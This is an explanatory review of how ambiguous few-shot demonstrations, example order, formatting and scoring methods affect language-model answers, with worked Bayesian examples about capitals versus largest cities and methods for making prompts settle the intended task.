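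The activations are weaker evidence for this reading than they first appear. On ambiguous prompts, Yang and colleagues found less activity in the heads for "even" and more in the heads for "first". The "first" heads yield words such as "first" and "beginning", but the "even" heads yield "pair", "two" and "duo". One of the "even" heads also appears in the singular-to-plural task, where it yields "trio" and "dozen". The "even" heads may respond to quantity, or to the fact that each list has two numbers, rather than to evenness.

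Even an experiment that isn't about ambiguity can include questions whose answers the examples don't determine. Han-yu Wang gave small Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, four pairs of numbers labelled A or B by a hidden rule. Among the attention heads most sensitive to the labels, one group supported the correct answer and another suppressed it. Removing the suppressing group raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The largest gain was from 54.6% to 61.4%.

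The part of the model that seems to work against the right answer may be following another rule that also fits the demonstrations. In the example given for the rule "A if the numbers add up to more than 7", the demonstrations are 3, 5 → A; 1, 2 → B; 4, 5 → A; and 2, 3 → B. They also fit "A if the second number is more than 3", which is another of the hidden rules. For the query 6, 3, the first rule gives A and the second gives B.

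If the numbers are drawn evenly from 0 to 7, about 57% of the prompts built on the sum rule have four demonstrations that also fit at least one single-number rule (first number above 3, or second number above 3). In about 16% of the sum-rule prompts, a single-number rule fits all four demonstrations but gives a different answer to the query. Some of the heads that suppress the "correct" answer could therefore be supporting another answer that the prompt allows. This can't explain everything Han-yu Wang found, since the suppressing heads also appeared with a different family of rules, but it makes it less clear that these heads oppose the task.

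### North Korea and the Bluesmobile

Yang and colleagues' other example is the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". The intended task is to name a product's producer, so the answer for the Bluesmobile, the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, should be Dodge. The model output "America" instead.

Hwasong-6 is a missile, and North Korea is both its producer and its country, so that demonstration fits two tasks. "Siri: Apple" fits only one of them, since Apple is not a country. The prompt as a whole therefore isn't ambiguous between producer and country, even though one of its demonstrations is. Here the model had the evidence it needed and its answer went against that evidence, which makes this a wrong answer in a way that the number-list result isn't. (A vaguer rule, such as "where it comes from", would fit both demonstrations and allow "America", but the rival that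 Yang and colleagues measured was the country.)

If the two tasks started out equally likely, "Siri: Apple" alone would put the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of producers, using the 1% error rate from the earlier worked example. An ideal predictor would still answer "America" only if it had a very strong prior for countries.

The model may have made the mistake because the ambiguous demonstration comes last, and later demonstrations often receive more attention. Another possible reason is that the model identified the task but failed to retrieve the car's maker. For a famous American film car, "America" is presumably easier to retrieve than "Dodge". Moving "Siri: Apple" to second place would test the first explanation, and asking the model directly who made the Bluesmobile would test the second.

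Yang and colleagues compared prompts containing the Hwasong-6 pair with prompts containing clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google", using the same set of products as queries. The prompts with the Hwasong-6 pair had weaker activity in the producer heads and stronger activity in the country heads. This fits their idea that a competing task dilutes the signal for the intended one. But the same result would be expected just from having a country's name in the prompt, whether or not the model is considering a different task.

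The comparison doesn't show that the country heads caused the wrong answers. Yang and colleagues changed the activity of lexical heads in other experiments, but in the ambiguity tests they only measured it, and they call these analyses "exploratory". A much stronger test would be to suppress the country heads on the Hwasong-6 prompt and check whether the answer changes from "America" to "Dodge".

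The evidence also comes only from models that are small by current standards. The table of past-tense results is from a model with two billion parameters, and the largest model Wang and colleagues tested has 27 billion. The ambiguous prompts all involve one-step tasks with very short answers, so they provide little evidence about a model that writes out its reasoning first and could notice the ambiguity while doing so.

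None of these studies tested competition between the capital and largest-city tasks either, and the lexical heads would be poorly suited to studying it. On capital prompts, they yield words such as "cities", "towns" and "urban", and Yang and colleagues count a head as a capital head if its top ten words include either "city" or "capital". A prompt about largest cities would probably activate many of the same heads. To study this competition, researchers would need a measure that distinguishes the task that produces "Canberra" from the one that produces "Sydney".

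## How much prompt sensitivity does ambiguity explain?

Ambiguity probably explains only a modest part of the reported prompt sensitivity, although nobody has measured the share directly. Most of the best-known examples come from prompts that leave little doubt about the task. Their results depend instead on the order of the demonstrations, the formatting or how the experimenters scored the output. Ambiguity can make these effects worse, though, and it is the most natural explanation when replacing one demonstration changes the output from the correct answer for one task to the correct answer for another.

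### The same demonstrations in a different order

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled positive or negative, then asked it to label new ones. They tried ten sets of four reviews, each in every possible order. Reordering alone could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

They traced the variation to three biases. The model tended to repeat the most frequent label in the prompt (majority-label bias) and the last one (recency bias). It was also more likely to output words that were common in its training text (common-token bias). Recency could outweigh frequency. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

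To correct for these biases, Zhao and colleagues replaced the new review with "N/A", which should be equally likely to get either label. In one prompt it scored 61.8% positive. Their correction divides each label's probability by its score on "N/A" and rescales the results to add up to 1. A real review that scored 60% positive with that prompt would drop to about 48%, so its label would change. The correction doesn't consider which task the model infers, and a prompt that says "Sentiment: Positive" leaves little doubt about the task anyway.

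*Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tested all 24 orders of four labelled reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Calibration raised accuracy but left much of the variation across orders.

If the demonstrations are independent draws from one task, their order carries no information about the task, because multiplying the same probability ratios in a different order gives the same odds. Order effects therefore need another cause. Lu and colleagues found one order that gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next size down. This difference is hard to reconcile with a Bayesian account that drops the independence assumption and treats recent lines as better evidence because ordinary text drifts between subjects. Under that account, models trained on the same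 text should prefer the same orders.

Ambiguity can still determine whether an order effect changes the answer. In the earlier example, the prior odds are 9 to 1 in favour of capitals. Suppose the model discounts earlier demonstrations, so that a diagnostic one multiplies the odds in favour of largest cities by 99 in third place, by $99^{0.7}$ in second and by $99^{0.4}$ in first (the exponents are invented). If Australia → Sydney is the only diagnostic demonstration of the three, New York has a probability of 0.92 when Sydney comes last and 0.41 when it comes first. If Turkey → Istanbul replaces one of the other two, New York stays above 0.94 in every order. The discount causes the order effect, but it changes the answer only when the demonstrations give little evidence about the task.

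Order effects seem smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 nano and open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. For each benchmark, they drew ten sets of demonstrations and tried each set in ten orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 1.97 percentage points across orders and 2.25 across sets. They didn't test the full-size GPT-5 or any Claude model.

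A new set of demonstrations can change the evidence about the task and a new order can't, so comparing the two figures gives a rough idea of how much content matters. If a new set brings as much positional noise as a reshuffle, plus a separate content effect, that effect has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2.25^2 - 1.97^2} \approx 1.1$ points and accounts for roughly a quarter of the variance between sets. For GPT-5 nano, order mattered more than the choice of demonstrations, so the same subtraction leaves no variance for content to explain. Content also includes much besides ambiguity, such as how closely a demonstration resembles the query, so ambiguity can hardly be the main cause of prompt sensitivity on these benchmarks.

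### Format and wording as evidence

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the demonstrations and their order fixed on 53 tasks. They varied only the formatting, such as capitalization, spacing and the punctuation after a heading like "Passage". The median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76.

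Most of this variation probably has little to do with competing tasks. Format can be evidence about the task, as a column headed "Capital" would be, but it is hard to see which task "PASSAGE" would favour over "Passage", and these prompts also contained an instruction. The formats that suited one model often didn't suit another, as with the example orders that Lu and colleagues tested.

Wording can provide much stronger evidence. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) added a false statement, such as "The answer is (B)", to each of 500 multiple-choice questions and changed only the label in front of it. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 95.6% of the time when the label was "Instruction:", 11.4% when it was "Example:", and 72.4% when there was no label.

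These statements show how much one word can change the way a recent model uses the text that follows, although they weren't few-shot demonstrations. The change is fairly reasonable, since an example's answer usually belongs to a different question.

Tong and colleagues found a related effect with arithmetic symbols in two Qwen3 models. When the demonstrations consistently used a multiplication sign for addition, the models' confidence in the correct digits recovered as the number of demonstrations grew. When the symbols varied from one demonstration to the next, confidence stayed low and erratic. More demonstrations can clarify what an unusual symbol means if it is used consistently, but the model has to work out a varying symbol again each time.

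### Why random labels can do so little harm

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used 26 datasets and six language models, each with two ways of computing predictions. When they replaced the correct labels in sixteen demonstrations with random ones, performance generally fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. It often fell further when they took the input texts from an unrelated source or, with the standard way of computing predictions, when they replaced the label words with random English words.

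The random-label result provides little evidence about whether a single pair such as Australia → Sydney can change the answer. The two seem to conflict, because swapping one city for another shouldn't matter if models largely ignore which output goes with which input. But in a task such as sentiment analysis, the reviews and the words "positive" and "negative" already point to a familiar task. The capital and largest-city tasks share the same kinds of input and output, so only the pairing can separate them.

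Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling In-Context Learning* that random labels did little harm when the model recognised the task and no demonstration resembled the query. When the model didn't recognise the task, it copied the labels of similar demonstrations, right or wrong.

They judged whether the model had recognized the task by translating its internal state at the last label into words. After France → Paris and Germany → Berlin, "capital" was the top-ranked word at one layer of Llama-2-7B. Both pairs also fit "largest city", so the model could be defaulting to the capital task rather than recognizing it from the examples.

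### Is the sensitivity in the scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that scoring methods produce much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that differed in wording and answer format. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored Gemma-2 by the probability it gave each answer option. Its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When they had another language model judge whether Gemma-2's written answers were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points.

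Human annotators largely agreed with the judge, so the stability probably didn't come from lenient marking. On mathematics problems, a conventional program that recognised equivalent answers also gave stable scores. These results cast some doubt on the size of the older format effects, because Sclar and colleagues mainly compared option probabilities too. They are less relevant to order effects, because Hua and colleagues varied the templates and left demonstrations out of the comparison.

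Accuracy can stay stable across templates while individual answers change. The annotators marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 ARC-Challenge questions under all 12 templates. For 14% of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others, even though overall accuracy barely moved. On GPQA Diamond, a harder science benchmark, the figure was 48%. The answers that became right offset those that became wrong. Someone who asks a single question could therefore see more instability than they would expect from a benchmark score.

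### Missing instructions and stable mistakes

Underspecified prompts may account for another part of the sensitivity. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that specified the task and the permitted labels, using models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy typically varied by 20 to 30 percentage points across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 across the others. Adding two demonstrations per label reduced the variation most consistently.

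Pecher and colleagues use "underspecification" to cover more than competing tasks, so those figures don't show that ambiguity causes nearly all the sensitivity. A minimal prompt may not show the model that it should answer at all, and the model may simply continue the text. The models often gave every permitted label a very low probability, so tiny differences decided the answer. An instruction can fix these problems even when no other task was a serious candidate. On a dataset of news articles, however, instructions made all the models less accurate.

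An unclear prompt can also produce the same wrong answer every time. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) had three coding models repeatedly write programs from each task description, then ran the programs to see whether they behaved alike. One task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs to find the largest number of any kind, but the intended answer was the largest integer.

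On over 10% of the original tasks in MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, the programs all behaved alike and were all wrong. On deliberately unclear versions, the rate could exceed 50%. Some of these failures may have been ordinary coding mistakes, especially in the original tasks, but counting changed answers to find ambiguity would have missed every case.

Richter and Papadakis also give a formula for the number of samples needed to call a model's behaviour stable. If 59 programs in a row behave alike, one can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future programs would differ. The formula applies to repeated samples from one prompt, so an answer could pass the test and still change after a small edit to the prompt.

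### Errors that more demonstrations can't fix

Comparing diagnostic and non-diagnostic queries is not enough to measure the effect of ambiguity. Wibisono and Wang (2024) made this comparison with capitals in *From Unstructured Data to In-Context Learning*, and their results show why. They gave LLaMA 2 six countries with their capitals, then asked it to complete a seventh pair. In three of the six pairs, the capital wasn't the country's largest city.

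The model named the right capital for 96% of queries where the capital was also the largest city, but for only 58% of the others. For US states, the figures were 84% and 69%.

The country prompts weren't ambiguous between capitals and largest cities. With the prior and error rate from the earlier example, three diagnostic demonstrations would put the odds at over 8 million to 1 in favour of capitals, so something else probably accounts for most of the 38-point gap. LLaMA 2 may not have learned some of the less famous capitals, and demonstrations about other countries wouldn't supply them. It may also have favoured larger cities because they appear more often in its training text, as common-token bias would predict.

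The accuracy figures combine answers that named the largest city with other mistakes. Even with separate figures, "Sydney" after a prompt about capitals could come from choosing the wrong task, a bias toward famous cities, or a lack of information about Canberra.

### An experiment to isolate the effect

No published study appears to have swapped a single demonstration and compared how often answers change on diagnostic and non-diagnostic queries, for capitals and largest cities or a similar pair of tasks. Tong and colleagues say that replacing one demonstration can change the answer for the USA, but they didn't test this directly. In their tests with sports and people, they drew whole prompts from ambiguous or identifying pools and measured accuracy. Bakalova and colleagues also measured accuracy as they varied the number of ambiguous demonstrations.

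Tong and colleagues did control the evidence precisely in an arithmetic experiment. They trained small transformers to work out whether demonstrations showed addition, subtraction or multiplication, using remainders after division by 17. The pair (0, 0) gives 0 under all three tasks, so it is completely ambiguous. With eight demonstrations, the average error was 0.45 when about a quarter of them identified the task and 0.06 when all of them did. The format and number of demonstrations were the same, so the difference came from the evidence. But this experiment also compared separate prompts without counting how many answers changed between them.

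Yang and colleagues' number lists come closest to a single swap. Reversing two numbers in one demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 94% on the same new lists, so at least 94% of the answers changed. But this result comes from one pair of prompts, and there is no matching figure for non-diagnostic queries.

A proper test could start with Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris. The experimenters would replace the second pair with either Egypt → Cairo, which leaves both tasks possible, or Australia → Sydney, which favours largest cities. They would keep the format and the positions the same and ask about both the USA and Peru, where Lima is the capital and the largest city. The earlier worked example makes these predictions:

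| Replacement for France → Paris | Answer for the USA | Answer for Peru |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt → Cairo | Washington, D.C., as before | Lima, as before |
| Australia → Sydney | changes to New York | Lima, as before |

The experimenters would repeat this with many countries and record the share of answers that changed, $F$, for each combination. The effect of resolving the ambiguity would then be

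$$\Delta = \big(F_{\text{Sydney, USA}} - F_{\text{Cairo, USA}}\big) - \big(F_{\text{Sydney, Peru}} - F_{\text{Cairo, Peru}}\big).$$

Here each name stands for all swaps or queries of its kind. Subtracting the figures for the Cairo swaps removes changes that happen after any edit, including those that are more common on diagnostic queries. Subtracting the Peru figures removes any general disruption from a demonstration like Australia → Sydney.

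A large $\Delta$ would show that models respond to evidence about the task, which is what a user should want. To test whether ambiguity also makes them respond to irrelevant edits, experimenters could make the Cairo swap in a prompt that already contained several diagnostic demonstrations of capitals. If the swap changed answers for the USA more often in the ambiguous prompt, ambiguity would be making the model less stable even when the edit provided no new evidence.

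To rule out missing knowledge, the experimenters could ask each model directly for every capital and largest city, and drop the countries it got wrong. They could also repeat the test with Australia → Canberra in place of Sydney. A model biased toward famous cities would still tend to answer New York, while one that followed the demonstrations would answer Washington, D.C.

The number of countries limits the test in practice. Wibisono and Wang counted 160 countries with more than a million people, and only 31 had a capital that wasn't the largest city. A test with 500 diagnostic queries would use each of these about 16 times, so the results wouldn't be 500 independent observations. There are more verbs, and a model is unlikely to fail because it doesn't know the past tense of "swim". But ambiguous past-tense pairs such as let → let repeat the input word, so a swap would change the amount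 of repetition as well as the evidence. The Japanese translation pairs that Wang and colleagues used avoid this problem.

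## How can a prompt be made to settle the task?

The most direct way to fix an ambiguous prompt is to replace demonstrations on which the competing rules agree with ones on which they differ. To find demonstrations that separate the rules, a user can write down the intended rule and its serious rivals, then work out the output each rule gives for a few inputs.

| Country | Capital | Largest city | Largest built-up area | Best-known city (arguably) |
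|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Turkey | Ankara | Istanbul | Istanbul | Istanbul |
| Australia | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Sydney |
| Brazil | Brasília | São Paulo | São Paulo | Rio de Janeiro |

A user who wants capitals can use any row except France's, since Ankara, Canberra and Brasília each fit only the capital rule. A user who wants largest cities has to choose examples more carefully. Australia → Sydney rules out capitals and built-up areas but still fits the best-known-city rule. Brazil → São Paulo rules out capitals and best-known cities but still fits the built-up-area rule. Using both examples leaves only the largest-city rule. Pairing Australia → Sydney with Turkey → Istanbul would work less well, because the Turkish example only adds evidence against capitals.

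Two demonstrations against each serious rival hypothesis are safer than one. In the earlier worked examples, an answer that depended on a single demonstration could flip when the user deleted or moved it, but adding a second kept New York the most likely answer.

Real models can need more than two identifying demonstrations. Tong and colleagues asked a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model for the sport associated with a country. It gave the intended sport 18% of the time with two identifying demonstrations and 12% with two ambiguous ones. With eight demonstrations, it did so 56% of the time when they were identifying and 16% when they were ambiguous. The identifying demonstrations only had to suggest one rule strongly, not exclude every rival, and the model may not have known some of the sports. More demonstrations didn't always help. When the task was to name a person associated with a company,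 the 235-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 94% with two identifying demonstrations to 85% with eight.

### Naming the task

Words that describe the task can distinguish two rules on any input, whereas demonstrations without them can do so only on inputs where the rules disagree. "The capital of Japan → Tokyo" fits one column of the table, although Tokyo on its own fits all four. An instruction can also distinguish the rules. If "Name the largest city" is 1,000 times more likely in a prompt about largest cities than in one about capitals, adding it turns the earlier prior odds of 1 to 9 into 111 to 1. New York then has a probability of 0.99 without any diagnostic demonstration.

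Si and colleagues compared four ways of steering GPT-3 towards one of two features that fit the same sixteen demonstrations:

- label words that describe the feature, such as "short" and "long" in place of 0 and 1
- an instruction to use the feature
- a stock explanation before each label, such as a sentence pointing out that the review ends with an exclamation mark
- diagnostic demonstrations in place of half the ambiguous ones

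They tried each method separately. The table gives the starting h-accuracy for the intended feature, then the change in percentage points.

| Method | davinci, towards the standard label | text-davinci-002, towards the standard label | davinci, towards the rival feature | text-davinci-002, towards the rival feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting score) | 39.5% | 59.1% | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| Label words | +11.9 | +7.1 | +15.6 | +24.4 |
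| Instruction | +1.6 | +12.2 | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Explanations | +14.4 | +6.9 | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Diagnostic demonstrations | +12.9 | +9.4 | +18.6 | +21.1 |

(The averages for the standard label leave out the sentiment data.)

Instructions barely helped davinci, which OpenAI hadn't trained to follow them. All three verbal methods steered text-davinci-002 towards the rival feature more than diagnostic demonstrations did. By the earlier calculation, eight diagnostic demonstrations should have been far more than enough to identify the task, but even with explanations, the best method, the model labelled only about 64% of the test items by the rival feature.

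The averages hide large differences between features. The next table adds the changes to the starting scores for text-davinci-002 on MultiNLI, a dataset where the standard task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each column shows results for a different rival feature.

| Method | Government text or fiction | Negation in the second sentence | Which sentence is longer | Word overlap |
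|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 39.2% |
| Label words | 95.5% | 33.8% | 22.8% | 36.0% |
| Instruction | 70.7% | 63.4% | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Explanations | 76.4% | 43.8% | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| Diagnostic demonstrations | 66.0% | 35.4% | 40.1% | 51.9% |

The best method differs from column to column. Label words worked very well for genre but slightly lowered the score for length. A model that had switched to length but judged it at random would score about 50%, so 22.8% means that text-davinci-002 was mostly still following the standard label. On the film and restaurant reviews, it kept following sentiment even when the instruction or half the demonstrations pointed to punctuation. The methods worked better on CivilComments, where the model didn't strongly favor either feature to begin with.

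### Instructions on older and newer models

The AmbiBench results for instructions are similar. When Tamkin and colleagues added an instruction naming the feature to the two-sentence test, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models did much worse, including the 175-billion-parameter davinci and the smaller models OpenAI had trained with human feedback. A model apparently needed both size and that training before it could use even a simple instruction to choose between tasks.

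All of these models date from 2022 or earlier, and more recent work suggests that a direct instruction now often works better. Gavrikov and colleagues' direct instructions steered Gemma-4-12B between stacked pictures where solved examples had failed, and fuller instructions removed most of the variation between prompts in Pecher and colleagues' multiple-choice tests. The ranking in Si and colleagues' table may well be out of date, though neither group compared the four methods on text demonstrations that fit two tasks.

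Developers, unlike prompt writers, can also train a model on ambiguous prompts. Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on four AmbiBench tasks and tested it on the other two, whose features never appeared in the fine-tuning data. Training on ambiguous prompts brought it level with text-davinci-002, while training on unambiguous ones didn't help. The unambiguous prompts used the same kinds of sentence but varied only one feature at a time (the subject might be a human or an animal while the location was always indoors), so the benefit came from practice at telling tasks apart rather than familiarity with the format. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-002 may have had similar practice, if some of its training examples combined a vague instruction with a few demonstrations. However, every AmbiBench task involves a choice between two features in sentences built from templates.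 Davinci may have learned to make only that kind of choice, which would be of little use when the competing tasks are less obvious.

### Demonstrations against a wrong instruction

An instruction can also favour the wrong task. Suppose a prompt has the heading "Name the capital" but its demonstrations show largest cities, and the heading favours capitals by 1,000 to 1. Combined with the prior, the odds are 9,000 to 1 against largest cities. One diagnostic demonstration reduces this to 91 to 1, two make the odds roughly even, and three make them 108 to 1 in favour. The user needs about one and a half extra diagnostic demonstrations to offset the wrong heading, however long the prompt is.

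Tong and colleagues tested this idea in the earlier arithmetic experiment, where the outputs were always sums but the symbol between the numbers could be wrong. They gave the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 between 1 and 50 demonstrations. With a plus sign throughout, their measure of sensitivity stayed near zero. With a multiplication sign throughout, it started high and fell as demonstrations were added. When the sign in each demonstration was randomly chosen from multiplication, division and minus, sensitivity rose as demonstrations were added.

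It isn't entirely clear what they measured. The main text of their March 2026 paper describes how strongly the output responds to the instruction tokens, but the appendix plots the "discrete gradients" of the log-probabilities of the correct digits, which their October paper explains as changes from one number of demonstrations to the next. These gradients show how much the model's confidence fluctuates as the prompt grows, rather than how sensitive it is to the instruction's wording. Either way, a user who needs unusual notation should choose one symbol and stick to it.

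### Does inconsistent wording prevent convergence?

To explain the erratic case, Tong and colleagues offer a theorem that they title a "failure of convergence". Let $I$ be the list of instructions, one per demonstration, let $f(I)$ be the probability of an answer given that list, and let $f^*$ be its probability under the true task. The theorem states that for large numbers of demonstrations $N$,

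$$|f(I) - f^*| \le O\big(e^{L^2}\big)\,\big(\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \epsilon\big),$$

where $L$ limits how fast the prediction can change as the instructions change. The term $\epsilon$ doesn't shrink as $N$ grows, and from this they conclude that the prediction may never settle on the right task.

The inequality gives only an upper bound on the error, so it can't show that convergence fails. The actual error could be much smaller than the bound. Proving failure would require a lower bound on the error or an example in which the error persists.

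The leftover term comes from the method of proof, in which Tong and colleagues approximate the prediction by a polynomial. Raising the polynomial's degree improves the approximation, but it also multiplies the bound by a factor that grows much faster, so no choice of degree brings the whole bound to zero. A bound that grows without limit is uninformative, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

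In fact, a simpler argument from the same assumptions gives convergence. Suppose that the list of instructions lies within a distance $R$ of a list of correct ones, in the space of numbers that represents them. Let $G$ limit how fast an instruction's log-probability can change with distance. The paper uses these quantities to bound the odds of a rival task $t$ close to the correct list, and the same calculation works further out:

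$$\frac{p(t \mid \text{prompt})}{p(t^* \mid \text{prompt})} \le C\, e^{2GR\sqrt{N}}\, e^{-\alpha N}.$$

The constant $C$ collects the terms that don't grow with $N$. If $R$ is fixed, as the theorem assumes, $\alpha N$ eventually outgrows $2GR\sqrt{N}$, and the odds of every rival fall to zero.

However, a fixed $R$ is unrealistic. If each of $N$ instructions is a distance $\delta$ from a correct one, the whole list is $\delta\sqrt{N}$ away, and the exponent becomes $(2G\delta - \alpha)N$. The effect of the misleading instructions and the evidence from the demonstrations then both grow in proportion to $N$, so the bound guarantees that the right task wins only if $2G\delta$ is smaller than $\alpha$.

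In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, their October 2026 paper, Tong and colleagues replace the claim of failure with a conditional result of this kind. For large $N$,

$$\frac{1}{N}\log\frac{p(t \mid \text{prompt})}{p(t^* \mid \text{prompt})} \approx c_t - \kappa_t,$$

where $c_t$ is the average push that the instructions give towards the rival and $\kappa_t$ is the average evidence against it from the demonstrations. If $c_t$ stays below $\kappa_t$ for every rival, the prediction converges to the right task exponentially fast. If there are only two tasks and $c_t$ stays above $\kappa_t$, it converges to the wrong one. This second case is a real proof of failure, which the March theorem lacked.

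For example, suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds of the right task by 99 but also comes with a differently worded misleading instruction. If each instruction favours the rival task by 10 to 1, the odds of the right task still grow by a factor of 9.9 per demonstration. If each instruction favours the rival by 200 to 1, each added demonstration roughly halves those odds.

This account doesn't obviously predict the erratic results with mixed symbols. A multiplication sign favours multiplication, but a minus or division sign doesn't. Suppose three demonstrations use one of each sign, and each sign favours its own operation over addition by 1,000 to 1. The signs multiply the odds of multiplication over addition by 1,000, while the three sums divide them by $99^3$, or about 970,000, so an ideal predictor would settle on addition very quickly. Qwen3's erratic results may come from how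 it processes unfamiliar notation, which the theory of an ideal predictor doesn't cover.

The October result also depends on an extension of Bayes' rule. If an instruction never appeared with the task in training, its probability under that task is zero and the ordinary odds are undefined, so Tong and colleagues have to assume how the odds continue beyond the training data. They also count an instruction that the user copies into every demonstration as one piece of evidence, but count differently worded instructions separately. If an Indian English speaker uses "revert" to mean "reply" throughout a prompt, the mismatch therefore counts only once.

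Typos fall in between. If a share $\rho$ of the demonstrations contain distinct typos with an average penalty of $\Omega$, the guaranteed rate of convergence drops from $\alpha$ to $\alpha - \rho\Omega$. With the earlier rate of 0.43 and, for illustration, a penalty of 1 per typo, the guarantee holds as long as fewer than 43% of the demonstrations contain a typo.

### Asking the user

All these remedies require the user to notice the problem, but the model can also ask the user for clarification. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues, 2025) calls a request ambiguous when the user would reject some solutions that meet its stated requirements. In its method, the model generates candidate solutions and several questions, then works out the answer each candidate implies for each question. It asks the question whose answers divide the candidates most evenly,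 adds the user's reply to the prompt and repeats the process if necessary.

With $K$ equally likely candidates, a question that divides them into groups of sizes $n_1, n_2, \dots$ gives an expected

$$\log_2 K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_a n_a \log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. For a given number of possible answers, equal groups are best. The calculation is easy for the four rules in the table of cities:

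| Question to the user | Groups of rules | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| What should the output be for France? | 4 | 0 bits |
| What should the output be for Turkey? | 1 and 3 | 0.81 bits |
| Does the rule depend on population? | 2 and 2 | 1 bit |
| What should the output be for Australia? | 1, 2 and 1 | 1.5 bits |

Australia is the best country to ask the user about. An answer of Canberra or Melbourne would settle the rule at once. Sydney would leave "largest city" and "best-known city", and a question about Brazil could then separate them. The user's answer also goes into the prompt as a diagnostic demonstration. If the user only wants the answer for the USA, Turkey is just as good a question, because every rule except "capital" gives New York for the USA.

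On 48 programming tasks, Kobalczyk and colleagues had a model ask the user either to confirm a proposed test or to supply the correct output for a chosen input. After four questions, programs were more accurate when the model chose its questions by comparing candidates than when it wrote them without doing so. Asking for an output could be more informative than asking for a yes or no, but it takes more effort from the user. Comparing candidates helped more capable models less, and the newest model tested was GPT-4o-mini, so the benefit may be even smaller with today's models. The replies came from running a correct program, whereas a real user will sometimes answer incorrectly.

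In a guessing game about animals, the method worked considerably better when it treated all candidates as equally likely than when it used the model's own probabilities. The country example suggests why. If capitals and largest cities are the only candidates and are equally likely, asking about Australia provides 1 bit of information. If the model gives capitals a probability of 0.9, it would expect only 0.47 bits from the same question. A model that interrupts the user only for more than half a bit would then answer Washington, D.C. without asking, even when the user wanted the largest city.

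The method can only separate rules that the model generates, which is why Kobalczyk and colleagues instruct it to generate a diverse set. The method also doesn't determine whether a prompt is ambiguous or when to stop asking questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026) is a benchmark for deciding whether a task is ambiguous. It gives a data-science agent a task in which either the column to predict or the measure of success is unclear, and the agent must ask one question or output "NONE". A simulated user who knows the intended answer responds only to the literal question, so a vague question can waste the agent's one chance to clarify the task.

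A model can also list each interpretation with its answer instead of choosing one, as Saparina and Lapata trained theirs to do. Reading "Washington, D.C., if you want the capital; New York, if you want the largest city" takes the user less effort than answering a clarifying question. If a script needs one city for each of 200 countries, it is easier to have the user label Australia and, if necessary, Brazil before the script starts.
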